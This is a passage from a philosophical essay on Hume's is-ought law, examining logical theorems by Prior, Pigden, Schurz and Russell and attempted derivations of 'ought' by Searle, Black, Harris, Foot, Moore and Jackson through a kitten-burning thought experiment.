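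Some logicians reject the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, but the argument against Hume's law can be made without it. Humberstone gives such a version in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024). It assumes that the negation of a non-moral sentence is also non-moral. Let F be a non-moral sentence and E a moral one. "F or E" follows from F, so by Hume's law it must be non-moral. Its negation, "neither F nor E", is then non-moral too. "Not E" follows from that, so "not E" is non-moral, and so is its negation, "not not E". But E follows from "not not E", so a moral sentence follows from a non-moral one, contrary to Hume's law.

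Prior's arguments seem like a trick, partly because, as his colleague J. M. Shorter explained, they are useless to anyone who wants to know what to do. As Humberstone notes, the tea argument needs tea-drinking to be common in England and the coffee-drinkers' argument needs it not to be, so they can't both have true premises. Someone could argue the same way about the kitten, starting from "either the kitten is not on fire or W", adding that the kitten is on fire, and validly concluding W. But anyone who knows that the kitten is on fire has no reason to believe the first premise unless she already believes W.

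### Karmo's sorting and Maitzen's reply

Toomas Karmo (1988) turned this observation into a theorem about sound arguments, which are valid arguments with true premises. As Maitzen explains in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (1998), Karmo takes an ethical standard to settle the truth or falsity of every sentence that all sides agree is ethical, such as "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". One standard is correct. A sentence counts as ethical *in a world* if some standard makes it true in that world and another makes it false.

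In a world where the English drink tea, Prior's either-or sentence is true on every standard, so it is non-ethical there. In a world where they drink only coffee, its truth depends on what ought to happen to New Zealanders, so it is ethical there. Neither of Prior's arguments therefore soundly derives an ethical conclusion from non-ethical premises.

Karmo supposes that a sound argument in some world has an ethical conclusion. The conclusion is true on the correct standard because the argument is sound, and false on some other standard because it is ethical. A valid argument with a false conclusion has a false premise, so at least one premise is false on the other standard. That premise is true on the correct standard, so it is ethical too. In the kitten case, if W is ethical, every sound argument for it has an ethical premise.

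The drawback is that a sentence can change category when the facts change. "Everything Alfie says is true" is ethical if Alfie has said that everyone ought to be sincere, and non-ethical if he has only talked about the weather. Gillian Russell, a philosopher of logic, objects in her 2023 book that the kind of claim a sentence makes should depend on its content, not on what else happens to be true. Maitzen adds the odd case of "Capital punishment is wrong and Montreal is south of New York", which counts as non-ethical because it is false on every standard, although anyone who asserted it would be condemning capital punishment.

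Maitzen's main objection is a proposed counterexample. His example is about torturing babies for fun, but W does just as well:

1. Some ethical sentences are true.
2. Either no ethical sentence is true, or setting the kitten on fire is wrong.
3. So setting the kitten on fire is wrong.

Maitzen claims that neither premise is ethical. For line 2, he assumes that a nihilist world, in which no ethical sentence is true, is logically possible. Line 2 is true in that world because its first half is true, so it is not ethical there. But Karmo's definition makes line 2 ethical in every world, since some standards forbid burning kittens and others permit it.

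This seems to be a defect in Karmo's definition, but I doubt it helps anyone reach W from the facts. In the nihilist world line 1 is false, so the argument is unsound there. In a world where line 1 is true, line 2 can be true only if W is, and a reader of P who was unsure about W would be just as unsure about line 2.

### Pigden and the hedgehogs

Pigden avoids the dilemma by proving a result about words instead of sorting sentences. He first published it in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989). If an argument is valid and a non-logical word occurs in its conclusion but in none of its premises, then you can replace that word throughout the conclusion with any other word of the same grammatical type, and the argument will still be valid. Pigden says that such a word occurs *vacuously*. As with the two models, this is because a valid argument must stay valid however its non-logical words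 are reinterpreted, and the premises place no limit on a word they do not contain.

For example, if tea is popular in England, it follows that either tea is popular there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. The "ought" in Prior's conclusion contributes no more to the argument's validity than "hedgehogs" does here. Pigden's amended law is that "ought" can occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it occurs in the premises. The coffee-drinkers' argument is no exception, because "ought" already occurs in one of its premises. Applying this test to W quickly leads to absurdity, because if it followed logically from P that *b* is wrong, it would also follow that *b* is a hedgehog.

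The amended law covers every non-logical word, so nobody has to agree on a list of moral words. But it does not cover logical words such as "not" and "all", whose meanings are the same in every model, so it applies to "ought" only if "ought" is not a logical word. Russell (2022), in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, thinks this restricts logic too severely. Most people would say that "it is possible that the kitten is on fire" follows from "the kitten is on fire", and it would be strange to deny this because "possible" does not appear in the premise.

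### Schurz and bridge principles

Gerhard Schurz, in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), treats "it ought to be that" as a logical expression with its own rules, as do deontic logicians, who try to give a logic of obligation and permission. Many deontic logics include the rule that A and not-A can't both be obligatory. As a rule of logic, it follows from any premises, including premises about tea. The word "ought" is not vacuous here, because replacing "it ought to be that" with "it is possible that" often makes the rule false. For example, it is possible that it will rain and also possible that it won't.

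Schurz proved that a weaker form of Hume's law holds for a wide range of these logics. If a conclusion containing "ought" follows from consistent premises that do not contain it, then we can replace the predicates governed by the "ought" with any others, and the conclusion will still follow. In Prior's tea argument, for example, we can replace "shot" with "pampered". Pigden's example is the claim that we ought to shun power if power necessarily corrupts. If such premises entailed this, they would also entail that we ought not to shun power if it necessarily corrupts, so they give no guidance about what to do.

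The theorem holds only if the logic has no bridge principles. Schurz uses this term for principles in which the same schematic letter occurs both inside and outside the scope of "ought". The best-known example is "ought implies can", or "if A ought to be, then A is possible". It implies that if a neighbour could not have reached the kitten in time, then it is not true that she ought to have saved it, which is a conclusion about obligation drawn from a fact. George Mavrodes used the principle in 1964 as a counterexample to Hume's law. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on "Barriers to Implication"*, holds that the law is false because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory".

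Schurz can allow both of these principles. He showed that if they are the only bridge principles, any ought-free premises that entail "A ought to be" also entail "A is the case". In that case, P does not entail that the man ought not to burn the kitten. If it did, it would also entail that he does not burn it, but P describes him burning it.

Because of this condition, Schurz's theorem does not cover logics that include other bridge principles. An analytic naturalist may think that one such principle is true by the meaning of "ought", for instance that nobody ought to cause pain for fun, and the theorem gives no reason to think otherwise. Schurz also has to decide in advance which words are normative, and people often disagree about that.

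### Russell's barriers

In *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), Russell groups Hume's law with the theses that no conclusion about everything follows from premises about particular cases, none about the future follows from premises about the past and present, and none about what must be follows from premises about what is. Prior-style arguments work against all of them. For example, Pigden's review raises the same dilemma about the future by noting that "Moore was an Apostle" (a member of a Cambridge society) entails "either Moore was an Apostle or there will be a climate catastrophe". Russell takes these arguments as a reason to state the theses more carefully, since few people would give up the ones other than Hume's law.

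Her models contain a set of possible worlds, one of which is actual, and a smaller set of "superb" worlds in which everything is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that A" is true if A holds in every superb world. To *shift* a model is to change only which worlds are superb. A sentence is normative if some shift turns it from true to false in some model, and otherwise it is descriptive. Likewise, a set of premises is normative if some shift can make at least one of them false when all of them were true, and otherwise it is descriptive.

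In any model where P is true, the man burns the kitten in the actual world. If we change the model so that the actual world is the only superb one, P is still true, because nothing physical has changed. But "the man ought not to burn the kitten" is false, because he burns it in the only superb world. So P does not entail that he ought not to burn it.

Russell's theorem is that descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless every shift of every model of the premises makes the conclusion true. She found the exception by thinking about words like "I". David Lewis imagined two gods who know every impersonal truth, including which of them throws thunderbolts, but not which god they are. Neither can deduce "I throw thunderbolts". But if each knows that everyone lives on a mountain, each can deduce "I live on a mountain", because it is true whoever is speaking. Similarly, something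 impossible is not obligatory, whichever worlds are superb. Prior's tea argument also falls under the exception, because the either-or sentence stays true however we shift a model of the premise. The premises of the coffee-drinkers' argument are normative when taken together, because a shift can make the either-or sentence false.

When the premises are descriptive, the exception covers all and only the valid arguments, so the theorem does not rule out any of them. Every model counts as a shift of itself, so if every shift of every model of the premises makes the conclusion true, the premises entail the conclusion. Conversely, shifting leaves descriptive premises true, and so leaves true anything they entail. The theorem provides a test, since one shift of a model of P that makes a moral conclusion false shows that the conclusion does not follow from P. W fails this test, but that is a result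 about W and not a consequence of the theorem's general form. Russell's answer to the charge of triviality, which Humberstone quotes, is that an easy theorem suits Hume's law, which was never advanced mathematics.

Humberstone, reviewing the book in 2024, raises a different objection. Prior asked whether sentences can be sorted into moral and non-moral so that no moral sentence follows from non-moral ones. In the coffee-drinkers' argument, Russell instead sorts the premises as a set. Humberstone thinks this concedes that Prior was right about sentences and then changes the question. Campbell Brown's *Two Versions of Hume's Law* had made a related criticism of Russell's earlier theorem with Greg Restall, which put mixed sentences in neither category, whereas Prior assumed that every sentence belonged to one or the other.

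I think Humberstone is right about Prior, but conceding this may not matter much. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1958, before Prior's article, that a set of premises can have a property that no single premise has, so the evaluative element need not "come in whole". If we want to know whether someone could start from P and reach W, we should ask about P as a whole.

### Whether the barrier is special to morality

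People have often taken Hume's law to show that moral facts can't be natural facts, or that there are no moral facts. Pigden replies that a similar law holds for hedgehogs. No conclusion about hedgehogs follows logically from premises that do not contain the word "hedgehog", even if they describe small spiny animals in great detail. Yet nobody infers from this that hedgehogs are something more than those animals.

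Pigden distinguishes three theses that defenders of the "autonomy" of ethics tend to conflate. Logical autonomy is the thesis that moral conclusions do not follow from non-moral premises by logic alone. Semantic autonomy is the thesis that no moral word means the same as any non-moral expression, and that no definition connects the two. Ontological autonomy is the thesis that moral judgements need special moral facts to make them true. The hedgehog example shows that logical autonomy does not imply semantic autonomy, since he thinks "hedgehog" and "*Erinaceus europaeus*" are synonyms, even though logic alone does not take us from one to the other. The example of water shows that semantic autonomy does not imply ontological autonomy, because "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same stuff. A naturalist can therefore accept Hume's law, which is logical autonomy, while denying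 ontological autonomy.

Pigden gives the same answer to those who argue that W must express an attitude because this would best explain why we can't derive it. A simpler explanation is that a non-logical word missing from the premises can appear only vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument. This applies to "hedgehog" as well as "wrong", and hedgehog judgements do not express attitudes.

This answer is available only if "ought" is not a logical word, and Pigden and Schurz disagree about whether it is. On Schurz's account, Hume's law depends on features of "ought" and similar operators, such as "necessarily", so a theory of morality has something to explain. Pigden, an error theorist who says he would dislike the result, sketches a possible explanation. In deontic logic, whether A ought to be the case depends on what happens in ideal worlds rather than on how things are in this one.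 The best explanation might be that moral judgements prescribe how things should be rather than describe how they are.

Pigden's defence is that deontic logic is not logic. A truth of logic can't have a conceivable counterexample, and he thinks all the main principles of deontic logic have one. One principle is that obligations never conflict, but in Aeschylus, Orestes is obliged to kill Clytemnestra because she murdered his father, and obliged not to kill her because she is his mother. Another is that if A is obligatory and B is obligatory, then doing both is obligatory. Pigden says he ought to be a better father, and could be, and that the same goes for him as a husband, teacher, philosopher, runner and member of Amnesty International. But it is not true that he ought to be better at all of these at once, because nobody could manage it.

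A deontic logician can reply that these are conflicts between reasons, and that only the strongest reason creates a real obligation. But Pigden needs only the weaker claim that conflicts between real obligations are conceivable, and many readers of the *Oresteia* will grant him that.

Russell's work suggests that Pigden did not need to win this argument. She treats "ought" as a logical operator, as Schurz does, and finds the same kind of barrier to deriving claims about what will be the case. Yet nobody concludes from that barrier that predictions only express attitudes. Pigden makes this point himself in his 2025 review. It seems to me the best reason to deny that Hume's law favours expressivism, since it holds whichever side is right about deontic logic.

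Non-naturalists and expressivists might still complain that these theorems could never have helped them, and naturalists have a complaint too. *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* (2017) objects that proofs of this kind interfere with substantive debates about the nature of the ethical. For example, one of the models used for the kitten applies "wrong" to gold, and another makes the world in which the man burns the kitten the only superb one. A naturalist who thinks that causing pain for fun is wrong by definition will say that neither model fits the meaning of "wrong", just as a model in which some bachelors are married does not fit the meaning of "bachelor". Logic allows such models because logical validity does not depend on the meanings of non-logical words. John Searle's attempt to derive an "ought" from the fact that someone has made a promise relies on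 the meaning of "promise", so none of these theorems refutes it.

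## Deriving an ought from promises, goals, well-being and human nature

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), the American philosopher of language John Searle tried to refute Hume's law with an everyday example, a debt of five dollars. He did not say whether he meant the law as a claim about logic or about meaning. Pigden argues in *Hume on Is and Ought* that Searle must have meant the claim about meaning.

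### Searle's promise

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has put himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Line 1 is only a report that someone spoke, and line 5 contains an "ought". Searle adds premises where the steps need them and argues that none is evaluative. To get from line 1 to line 2, he adds the fact about English that anyone who says those words in the right conditions makes a promise, and the fact that those conditions held. Jones and Smith were awake and spoke English, and Jones was not joking, hypnotised or acting in a play.

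Searle thinks line 3 follows from what a promise is. Someone who says "I'm planning to be there" has stated an intention, while someone who promises to be there has taken on an obligation, and an analysis of promising has to include this difference. The last two steps use what Searle regards as tautologies: people who put themselves under an obligation are under it, and people ought to do what they are obligated to do. He adds "other things being equal" to both, because Smith might release Jones from the debt or something more important might override it.

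James and Judith Thomson objected that this qualification hides a moral premise, since "other things are equal" seems to mean that nothing makes it the case that Jones ought not to pay. Searle thought the condition holds whenever nobody can in fact give a reason against paying, but this answer is weak because what counts as a reason against paying is itself an evaluative question. His better answer was to move the phrase into the conclusion, so that the argument shows only that Jones ought to pay if other things are equal, which is still a moral conclusion. Pigden thinks the derivation fails, but he agrees that the Thomsons' objection does not defeat it.

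The "ought" enters with the word "promised" in line 2. Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, compared "promise" with words such as "infidel", which have factual conditions of use but also express a judgement. An atheist can work out whom a medieval preacher would have called an infidel without agreeing that there is anything wrong with being one. Similarly, someone who rejects promising can report that Jones did what other people call "promising". If line 2 is a report of this kind, it follows from line 1, but the rest of the argument shows only what Jones ought to do by other people's rules. If the speaker uses "promised" as someone who accepts the institution of promising, line 5 follows, but she has added a commitment that was not in line 1.

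Searle had considered a version of this objection, in which an anthropologist studying the Anglo-Saxons goes through the steps and concludes only that, according to them, Jones ought to pay. He replied that we can always construct a second argument about other people's opinions, but that this doesn't show the original argument fails. He also distinguished questions about an institution, such as whether people should have the practice of promising, from questions within it. Within the institution of promising, he thought, asking whether one ought to keep one's promises is like asking whether triangles have three sides.

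If promises were binding by definition, as triangles are three-sided by definition, nobody who understood the word "promise" could deny that promises bind. Pigden's counterexample is the philosopher William Godwin, who understood promising and denied it. Godwin argued in 1793 that, a few trivial matters aside, whatever a person promises to do is already right or already wrong. If it is right, he should do it anyway, and if it is wrong, he should not do it, however solemnly he promised. Godwin's opinion is eccentric, but it doesn't rest on a mistake about what "promise" means.

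Pigden then applies Searle's steps to a custom that has died out. In 1829 the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of scheming to introduce "Popery", and Wellington challenged him to a duel. Among gentlemen, a challenge put the other man under an obligation to fight or apologise. So Winchilsea was under that obligation, and therefore he ought to have fought or apologised. Anyone who understood duelling knew that its rules required this, including the many people who thought duelling barbaric. The argument therefore shows what Winchilsea ought to have done according to the rules of duelling, just as Searle's shows what Jones ought to do according to the rules of promising. To conclude that Jones morally ought to pay, Searle would have to add that people morally ought to follow those rules, which is a bridge principle.

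Searle later replied that obligations arise only from consent, and that Winchilsea had not consented to anything. But people have often believed they were born with obligations to their parents or king, and they do not seem to have misunderstood the word.

The man with the matches has made no promise, so P contains nothing like line 1. Suppose he had promised his sister to look after the kitten for the weekend. Searle's argument would then show that he ought to look after it, other things being equal, but the promise isn't what makes burning the kitten wrong, since burning a stray would be just as bad. If he had instead promised his friends that he would burn a kitten, the same steps would show that he ought to burn it, other things being equal. Searle can answer that other things are not equal, because burning a kitten is wrong. He concedes that people may have to make an evaluation when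 someone has promised to do something wrong. So the derivation can't give us W in this case, because we need W to know whether other things are equal.

### Chess moves and other goals

Max Black published another derivation in the same journal a few months later, having written it independently of Searle. It concerns the chess players Bobby Fischer and Mikhail Botvinnik:

1. Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik.
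2. The only way for Fischer to checkmate Botvinnik is to move the queen.
3. So Fischer should move the queen.

Here the "should" enters at line 3, and it seems to come from Fischer's goal. Kant called an imperative hypothetical if it applies to a person only because of something she wants, as in "if you want sugar, go to the shop before it closes". He contrasted these with categorical imperatives, such as "never lie", which are supposed to apply to people regardless of what they want. Hypothetical imperatives don't seem mysterious, because whether you should go to the shop if you want sugar depends on where the sugar is.

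Even so, Black's argument needs more premises than it appears to. Spielthenner (2008), in *Instrumental Reasoning Reconsidered*, describes two mountaineers who want to reach a peak and can get there only by the eastern route. It seems to follow that they should take it, but if they learn that a southern route leads to a lake they would rather see, they should go south. They still want to reach the peak, and the eastern route is still the only way up. Likewise, Fischer should move the queen only if there is nothing he wants more than to win, such as letting a sick friend enjoy a last victory. But the missing premises are facts about his preferences, so they don't help a defender of Hume's law.

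J. L. Mackie thought that line 3 only seems to break Hume's law, because it really means that *if* Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik, he should move the queen. *'Is', 'Ought' and the Voluntaristic Fallacy* (1997) rejects this reading, arguing that someone who says "if Fischer wants to" probably doesn't know whether he does. Someone who knows he does can leave out the "if" and state the conclusion categorically.

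But if we can always leave out the "if", bad goals cause trouble. Finlay (2008), in *Oughts and ends*, imagines a man called Max who is trying to escape the police and whose best chance is to mingle with the crowd. By Black's reasoning, Max ought to mingle with the crowd, even if what he really ought to do is give himself up. The same reasoning applies to the man with the matches:

1. The man wants to watch the kitten burn.
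2. The only way for him to watch it burn is to strike the match.
3. So he ought to strike the match.

Anyone who accepts Black's argument as it stands should accept this one too, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with W. Some philosophers reply that line 3 follows only if he ought to have the goal, which adds an "ought" to the premises. Others say that he ought only to avoid having the goal while refusing to take the means, and that he can do this by giving up the goal. Mark Schroeder holds that wanting something gives a person *a* reason to bring it about, which other reasons may easily outweigh.

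Finlay's own solution is that "ought" is always relative to some end. In order to escape, Max ought to mingle with the crowd, but in order to be arrested, he ought not to. These claims are compatible, and both are matters of fact. Finlay explains them with the "ought" of "it ought to rain tomorrow", which on his account means roughly that rain is more likely than the alternatives. "In order that *e*, it ought to be that *p*" then means roughly that, given that *e* comes about, *p* is more likely than any relevant alternative. So the claim about escaping means roughly that, if Max escapes, he is more likely to have mingled with the crowd than to have taken any relevant alternative.

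If this is right, some "ought" claims about the kitten do follow from P. In order that the kitten comes to no harm, the man ought to put the matches away. But P also implies that, in order that he sees a kitten burn, he ought to strike a match, and it does not settle which end to adopt. Finlay thinks that people who say flatly that he ought not to burn the kitten are using the same relative "ought" for rhetorical effect, without stating the end. A critic will say that a person who asserts W is doing more than reporting how to keep kittens safe.

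Black's method could also yield a derivation of W itself, if the burning frustrated one of the man's own goals. Most people who burned a kitten would frustrate several of their goals, such as staying out of court, keeping their friends and being able to sleep afterwards. But suppose the man lives alone, nobody will ever find out, and he'll feel no remorse. Then the burning frustrates none of his goals, so he is under no hypothetical imperative to stop. Yet almost everyone still believes W, and if anything his indifference makes them think worse of him.

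In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot accepted that such a man may have no reason to stop, but she still held that W is true. She suggested that moral rules are like the rules of etiquette, which apply even to people who don't care about them. It is rude to ignore an invitation even if you think manners are silly, but nobody supposes that you must therefore have a reason to reply. Similarly, the man's act is cruel and wrong whatever he wants, but whether he has a reason to refrain depends on what he cares about. People who do care about others can band together like volunteers. On this view, goals may explain why most of us have reason to act morally, but they do not explain why W is true.

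Another approach is to look for goals that nobody could lack. *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge* (Smith 2018) argues that some claims about what we ought to do follow from a priori truths about our nature. In other work, Michael Smith holds that any agent, just by being an agent, has reason to help other agents and not to interfere with them. A kitten acts on its wants, but it may not be an agent of the relevant kind. David Enoch objects more generally that a person could be content to be a "shmagent", someone who does everything that agents do except pursue the goals that agents supposedly can't avoid. Smith would have to show that being an agent rather than a shmagent matters, much as Searle would have to show that following the rules of promising matters.

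### Harris and Carroll on well-being

Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist and writer, proposed a standard that does not depend on what the agent wants. Harris (2010), in *Moral confusion in the name of "science"*, defended it against critics of a talk he had given at the TED conference. Applied to the kitten, his argument goes like this:

1. Nothing can matter except through the actual or possible experience of conscious creatures.
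2. So right and wrong depend on how actions affect the well-being of conscious creatures.
3. Well-being depends on the state of brains and of the world, so there are facts about it that science can in principle discover.
4. Setting the kitten on fire destroys its well-being and gives the man a moment's amusement.
5. So setting the kitten on fire is wrong.

This argument fits the kitten case much better than promises or goals do, because Harris counts the well-being of animals and the man's indifference doesn't change the result. P and Q supply line 4, but the moral words enter in line 2.

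To defend line 1, Harris asks us to imagine a source of value that has nothing to do with anyone's experience. He says it would be the least interesting thing in the universe. He adds that even people who base morality on the word of God care about well-being, because they think the most important changes in experience happen after death.

But line 2 does not follow from line 1, because Harris, like Rawlette, still has to show that the kitten's experience gives the man a reason to stop. The man agrees that experience matters, since he is burning the kitten for the sake of an experience, but he doesn't care about the kitten's.

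The physicist Sean Carroll objected that science could not establish line 2. In *You Can't Derive Ought from Is* (2010), he argued that when scientists disagree, we can at least imagine an observation that would settle the matter, even if nobody could make it. He asked what experiment would show whether only the consequences of an act matter or whether some acts are wrong in themselves. He also argued that no experiment could show what well-being is. If scientists manipulated an unconscious person's neurons one by one until they matched those of someone who is healthy, in love and eating a hot-fudge sundae, people would disagree about whether this was just as good as the real thing, but not about any measurement.

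Carroll also asks how to combine the well-being of different individuals. We might add it up or take an arithmetic or geometric mean. We would also have to decide whether to include embryos, dolphins and robots. These choices matter little when one man burns one kitten, but they matter if enough people enjoy watching, like the spectators who caused trouble for Rawlette's utilitarianism. Carroll adds that universal agreement about what is good would only be one more fact about people, who could all be mistaken.

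Carroll's test is stricter than the kitten argument requires. People can work out that Smith lacks knowledge in the story about Jones's Ford by thinking about the description, without an experiment. Similarly, if no experiment could settle whether W is true, W is not a finding of experimental science, but a reader of P and Q might still be able to reach it a priori. She would need a reason to accept line 2 that doesn't come from an experiment.

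Harris suggests that line 2 is a matter of using words sensibly. Just as physicists can ignore people who define "physics" to include astrology, he thinks we can ignore people who use "morality" for something unrelated to well-being. If Harris is stipulating that "wrong" means "bad for the well-being of conscious creatures", line 5 does follow, but the man can agree that the burning is wrong in this sense and still ask why he shouldn't do it. Harris could instead treat the connection as a discovery about what wrongness is, as naturalists such as Peter Railton do, but then he needs evidence for it.

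When critics asked why well-being should matter, Harris replied by asking why logical coherence or experimental evidence should matter. He argued that no framework can justify all of its own starting points, and that nobody gives up physics because of this. Carroll answered that people who accept all the assumptions of science still disagree about morality, whereas people who doubt physics in this way have rejected those assumptions.

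Harris's comparison may still be fair, since it is perhaps no worse to assume that well-being matters than to assume that evidence does. But the claim that well-being matters is then an assumption, or at best self-evident, as the intuitionists thought. So W follows from P, Q and a bridge principle that most people accept, and defenders of Hume's law never denied that.

Harris also tries to show that someone like the man with the matches is making a mistake. He says psychopaths have brain damage that cuts them off from deeply satisfying experiences such as empathy, so they don't know what they are missing. He adds that even a psychopath couldn't want to live in a world full of psychopaths. The claim about satisfaction may well be true, but the man's missing out on better experiences would be a strange explanation of what is wrong with burning the kitten. He could also happily live in a world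 full of people who burn kittens, because he wouldn't be one of their victims.

### Foot's natural goodness

By 2001 Foot had abandoned her view about hypothetical imperatives. She said so to Rick Lewis of the magazine Philosophy Now, who had come to interview her about her new book, *Natural Goodness*. Years later, Lewis found a memo from her inside a spare copy of the book. Philosophy Now's *Can an 'Ought' be Derived from an 'Is'?* prints it in full. On whether an "ought" can come from an "is", Foot wrote, "There is no difficulty about this." Her argument is about the care of children:

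1. Human children cannot survive without adult care, and unless adults cherish and teach them, they cannot grow up capable of love and friendship.
2. So human beings need adults to care for children if they are to flourish in the way that is possible for human beings.
3. A living thing is not as it ought to be if it lacks something that its species needs in order to flourish.
4. So adults who are cruel to children, or careless of their welfare, are not acting as they ought to act.

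The "ought" first appears in line 3. Foot thinks it is the ordinary "ought" that people use of any living thing. An owl that can't see in the dark is not as it should be, and a lioness that doesn't teach her cubs to hunt fails to do what she ought to. Foot expected readers to object that this has nothing to do with the *moral* "ought". She replied that the word keeps its meaning when we move from animals to humans, just as it does when we move from plants to animals.

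P seems to fix facts about owls and their eyes, so if Foot is right, moral facts need nothing beyond P. Still, calling an owl defective is different from blaming it. Foot agrees that only humans can act wrongly, because only humans can see reasons for acting and choose accordingly. In her view, a moral failing is a defect in a person's will, just as blindness is a defect in an owl's eyes.

But the normal life of a species may include cruelty. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs fathered by other males, which brings the mothers back into season sooner. By that standard, a male lion that spares the cubs seems defective. Humans have tortured prisoners and massacred their neighbours throughout history, and in early modern Paris crowds gathered at midsummer to watch cats burn on a bonfire. If people ought to do what is normal for human beings, tradition might even count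 in favour of burning the kitten.

Foot's answer in *Natural Goodness* starts by explaining what "normal" means. Following Michael Thompson, she holds that a statement about how a species lives is not a statistic, so it can be true that oaks have deep roots even if most living oaks are stunted. A typical feature matters only if it plays a part in the life of the species. A peacock's bright tail helps it to find a mate, so a peacock with a dull tail is defective. The blue patch on a blue tit's head, Foot assumes, plays no part in the bird's life, so a blue tit without one is merely unusual. Cruelty likewise belongs to the human good only if humans need it as peacocks need their tails, however many people have enjoyed it. Foot thinks humans need to be able to trust and help one another, and she quotes Peter Geach's remark that people need virtues as bees need stings. A bee may die when it stings,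 so a trait can be good in a member of a species even when it harms that individual. A man who benefits from being cruel may therefore still be defective.

This answers the objection about cruelty that is merely common, but it works less well against cruelty that aids survival or reproduction. Killing cubs helps male lions to reproduce, and cruelty to outsiders quite possibly helped some human groups to survive. Foot denies that the human good consists only of survival and reproduction, and says that a person is not defective for choosing not to have children. But if the human good includes more than biology can measure, someone has to decide what else it includes. In 2006 Scott Woodcock put this as a dilemma. If Foot relies on biological facts alone, she may have to approve of some terrible things. If she excludes them because they are terrible, she is relying on a moral judgement that does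 not come from the biology.

Foot's memo deals with children, and its argument is harder to apply to a kitten. A kitten is not human, and human beings could flourish even if some kittens did not. Foot could say that people need others to feel pity, and that a man who finds a kitten's agony funny lacks it. The wrongness of the burning would then depend on what his lack of pity means for human beings. But if people who burned kittens turned out to be devoted parents and loyal friends, the argument would lose its main premise, and W would seem just as true.

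Even if Foot is right about what humans need, someone could ask why he should care. In an essay for a collection on Foot's moral philosophy, John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires the power of reason. Wolves need to hunt together, and a wolf that eats without helping is a bad wolf. But a wolf that can think may wonder why it should do its share. Facts about what wolves need do not answer that question, and a person can ask the same question about what humans need.

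Foot came to believe that questions of this kind rest on a mistake about reasons. The man assumes that he reasons well as long as he gets what he wants, and so has reason to be moral only if it helps him do that. Foot, who credits the idea to Warren Quinn, replies that a person who efficiently pursues vile ends is not reasoning well, because good practical reasoning includes giving weight to things like a kitten's pain. If so, the man has a reason to put the matches away, whatever he wants. But this standard of good reasoning already includes a judgement about which ends are vile, and a reader of P who was unsure about W would be equally unsure about that judgement.

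## Whether "wrong" can be defined in descriptive terms

Searle, Harris and Foot each relied on a bridge principle that the man with the matches could reject without misunderstanding a word. A definition would be harder to reject. Suppose that "wrong" meant "causing pain for fun". Someone who read P and Q would know that the burning hurt the kitten and that the man did it for fun, so she could conclude W just by understanding "wrong". This definition is far too narrow, because theft and betrayal can be wrong too. But if any definition of "wrong" in descriptive words is correct, however long it is, and the burning meets it, then W follows a priori from P and Q, and the first half of claim 4 is false.

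### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argued that nobody could define "good" in this way. He thought there were three possibilities: "good" stands for something complex, which we could define by analysing it into parts, as we might define a horse; it means nothing; or it stands for something simple, which nobody can define. Shackel (2021) calls this an argument by exhaustion, since Moore reaches the third possibility by eliminating the other two.

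To eliminate the first, Moore tried out one of the more plausible definitions, that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. Everybody understands the question of whether it is good to desire to desire some thing A. If the definition were correct, this would be the question of whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, and nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind. Similarly, someone who asks whether pleasure is good is not wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. The test works equally well on words such as "right" and "ought", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out. For "wrong" it goes like this:

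1. Suppose that "wrong" means the same as some descriptive expression N, such as "causes more pain than pleasure".
2. Then anyone who knows that an act is N and asks whether it is wrong doesn't understand the words, like someone who asks whether an unmarried man is a bachelor.
3. But whatever N is, a person who understands all the words can sensibly ask whether an act that is N is wrong.
4. So "wrong" does not mean the same as N, whatever N is.

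Line 3 is easy to believe for short definitions, such as "causes more pain than pleasure." If enough spectators enjoy watching the kitten burn, the burning causes more pleasure than pain, yet people can still sensibly ask whether it is wrong, and most would say it is. But line 3 covers every possible N, including definitions nobody has thought of, and Moore tested only a few before inviting his readers to test the rest.

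Line 2 is weaker, because a correct definition need not be obvious. If someone found the right definition of "knowledge" tomorrow, many philosophers would doubt it, but that would not show that they had misunderstood the word. Frank Jackson compares this to long addition. Hatzimoysis (2002) gives an example in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*: 9 + 38 + 11 + 35 + 1 + 12 + 8 + 6 + 3 + 5 + 17 = 145. Anyone who can add understands both sides, but can reasonably doubt that they are equal until they have checked.

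Hatzimoysis thinks the comparison fails because both sides of the sum plainly refer to numbers, whereas philosophers dispute whether moral words refer to the same kind of thing as descriptive words, or to anything. He is right that the sum gives no reason to think any definition of "wrong" is correct. But Jackson only needs it to show that a definition can be correct even though competent people doubt it, and it does show that.

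"Open" in Moore's argument could mean two things. A question may be open to someone who hasn't yet thought it through, or it may stay open however long she thinks. Moore's examples are evidence of the first kind of openness, but his conclusion needs the second, which the analytic naturalist denies. Moore later admitted faults in how he had presented the argument, in an unfinished preface to a second edition.

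### Jackson's list of worlds

Moore allowed that the things we desire to desire might always be good, and perhaps even that all good things are things we desire to desire. He denied only that the two notions are the same. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson argued that a perfect match between a moral notion and a descriptive one is enough to make moral properties descriptive. The philosopher Robert Brandom quotes most of the passage in a set of course notes, *Jackson—Week 6* (2006). With W as the moral sentence, the argument runs:

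1. Take all the possible worlds in which W is true, and call them w1, w2 and so on.
2. For each world, write a sentence in purely descriptive words that gives its complete descriptive nature. Call these sentences D1, D2 and so on.
3. Join all these sentences with "or" and call the result D. It contains no moral words.
4. In any world where W is true, one of the descriptions is true, so D is true.
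5. In any world where D is true, W is true. If W were false in a world that fits D1, that world would match w1 in every descriptive respect and differ from it morally, and supervenience rules this out.
6. So W and D are true in exactly the same worlds.

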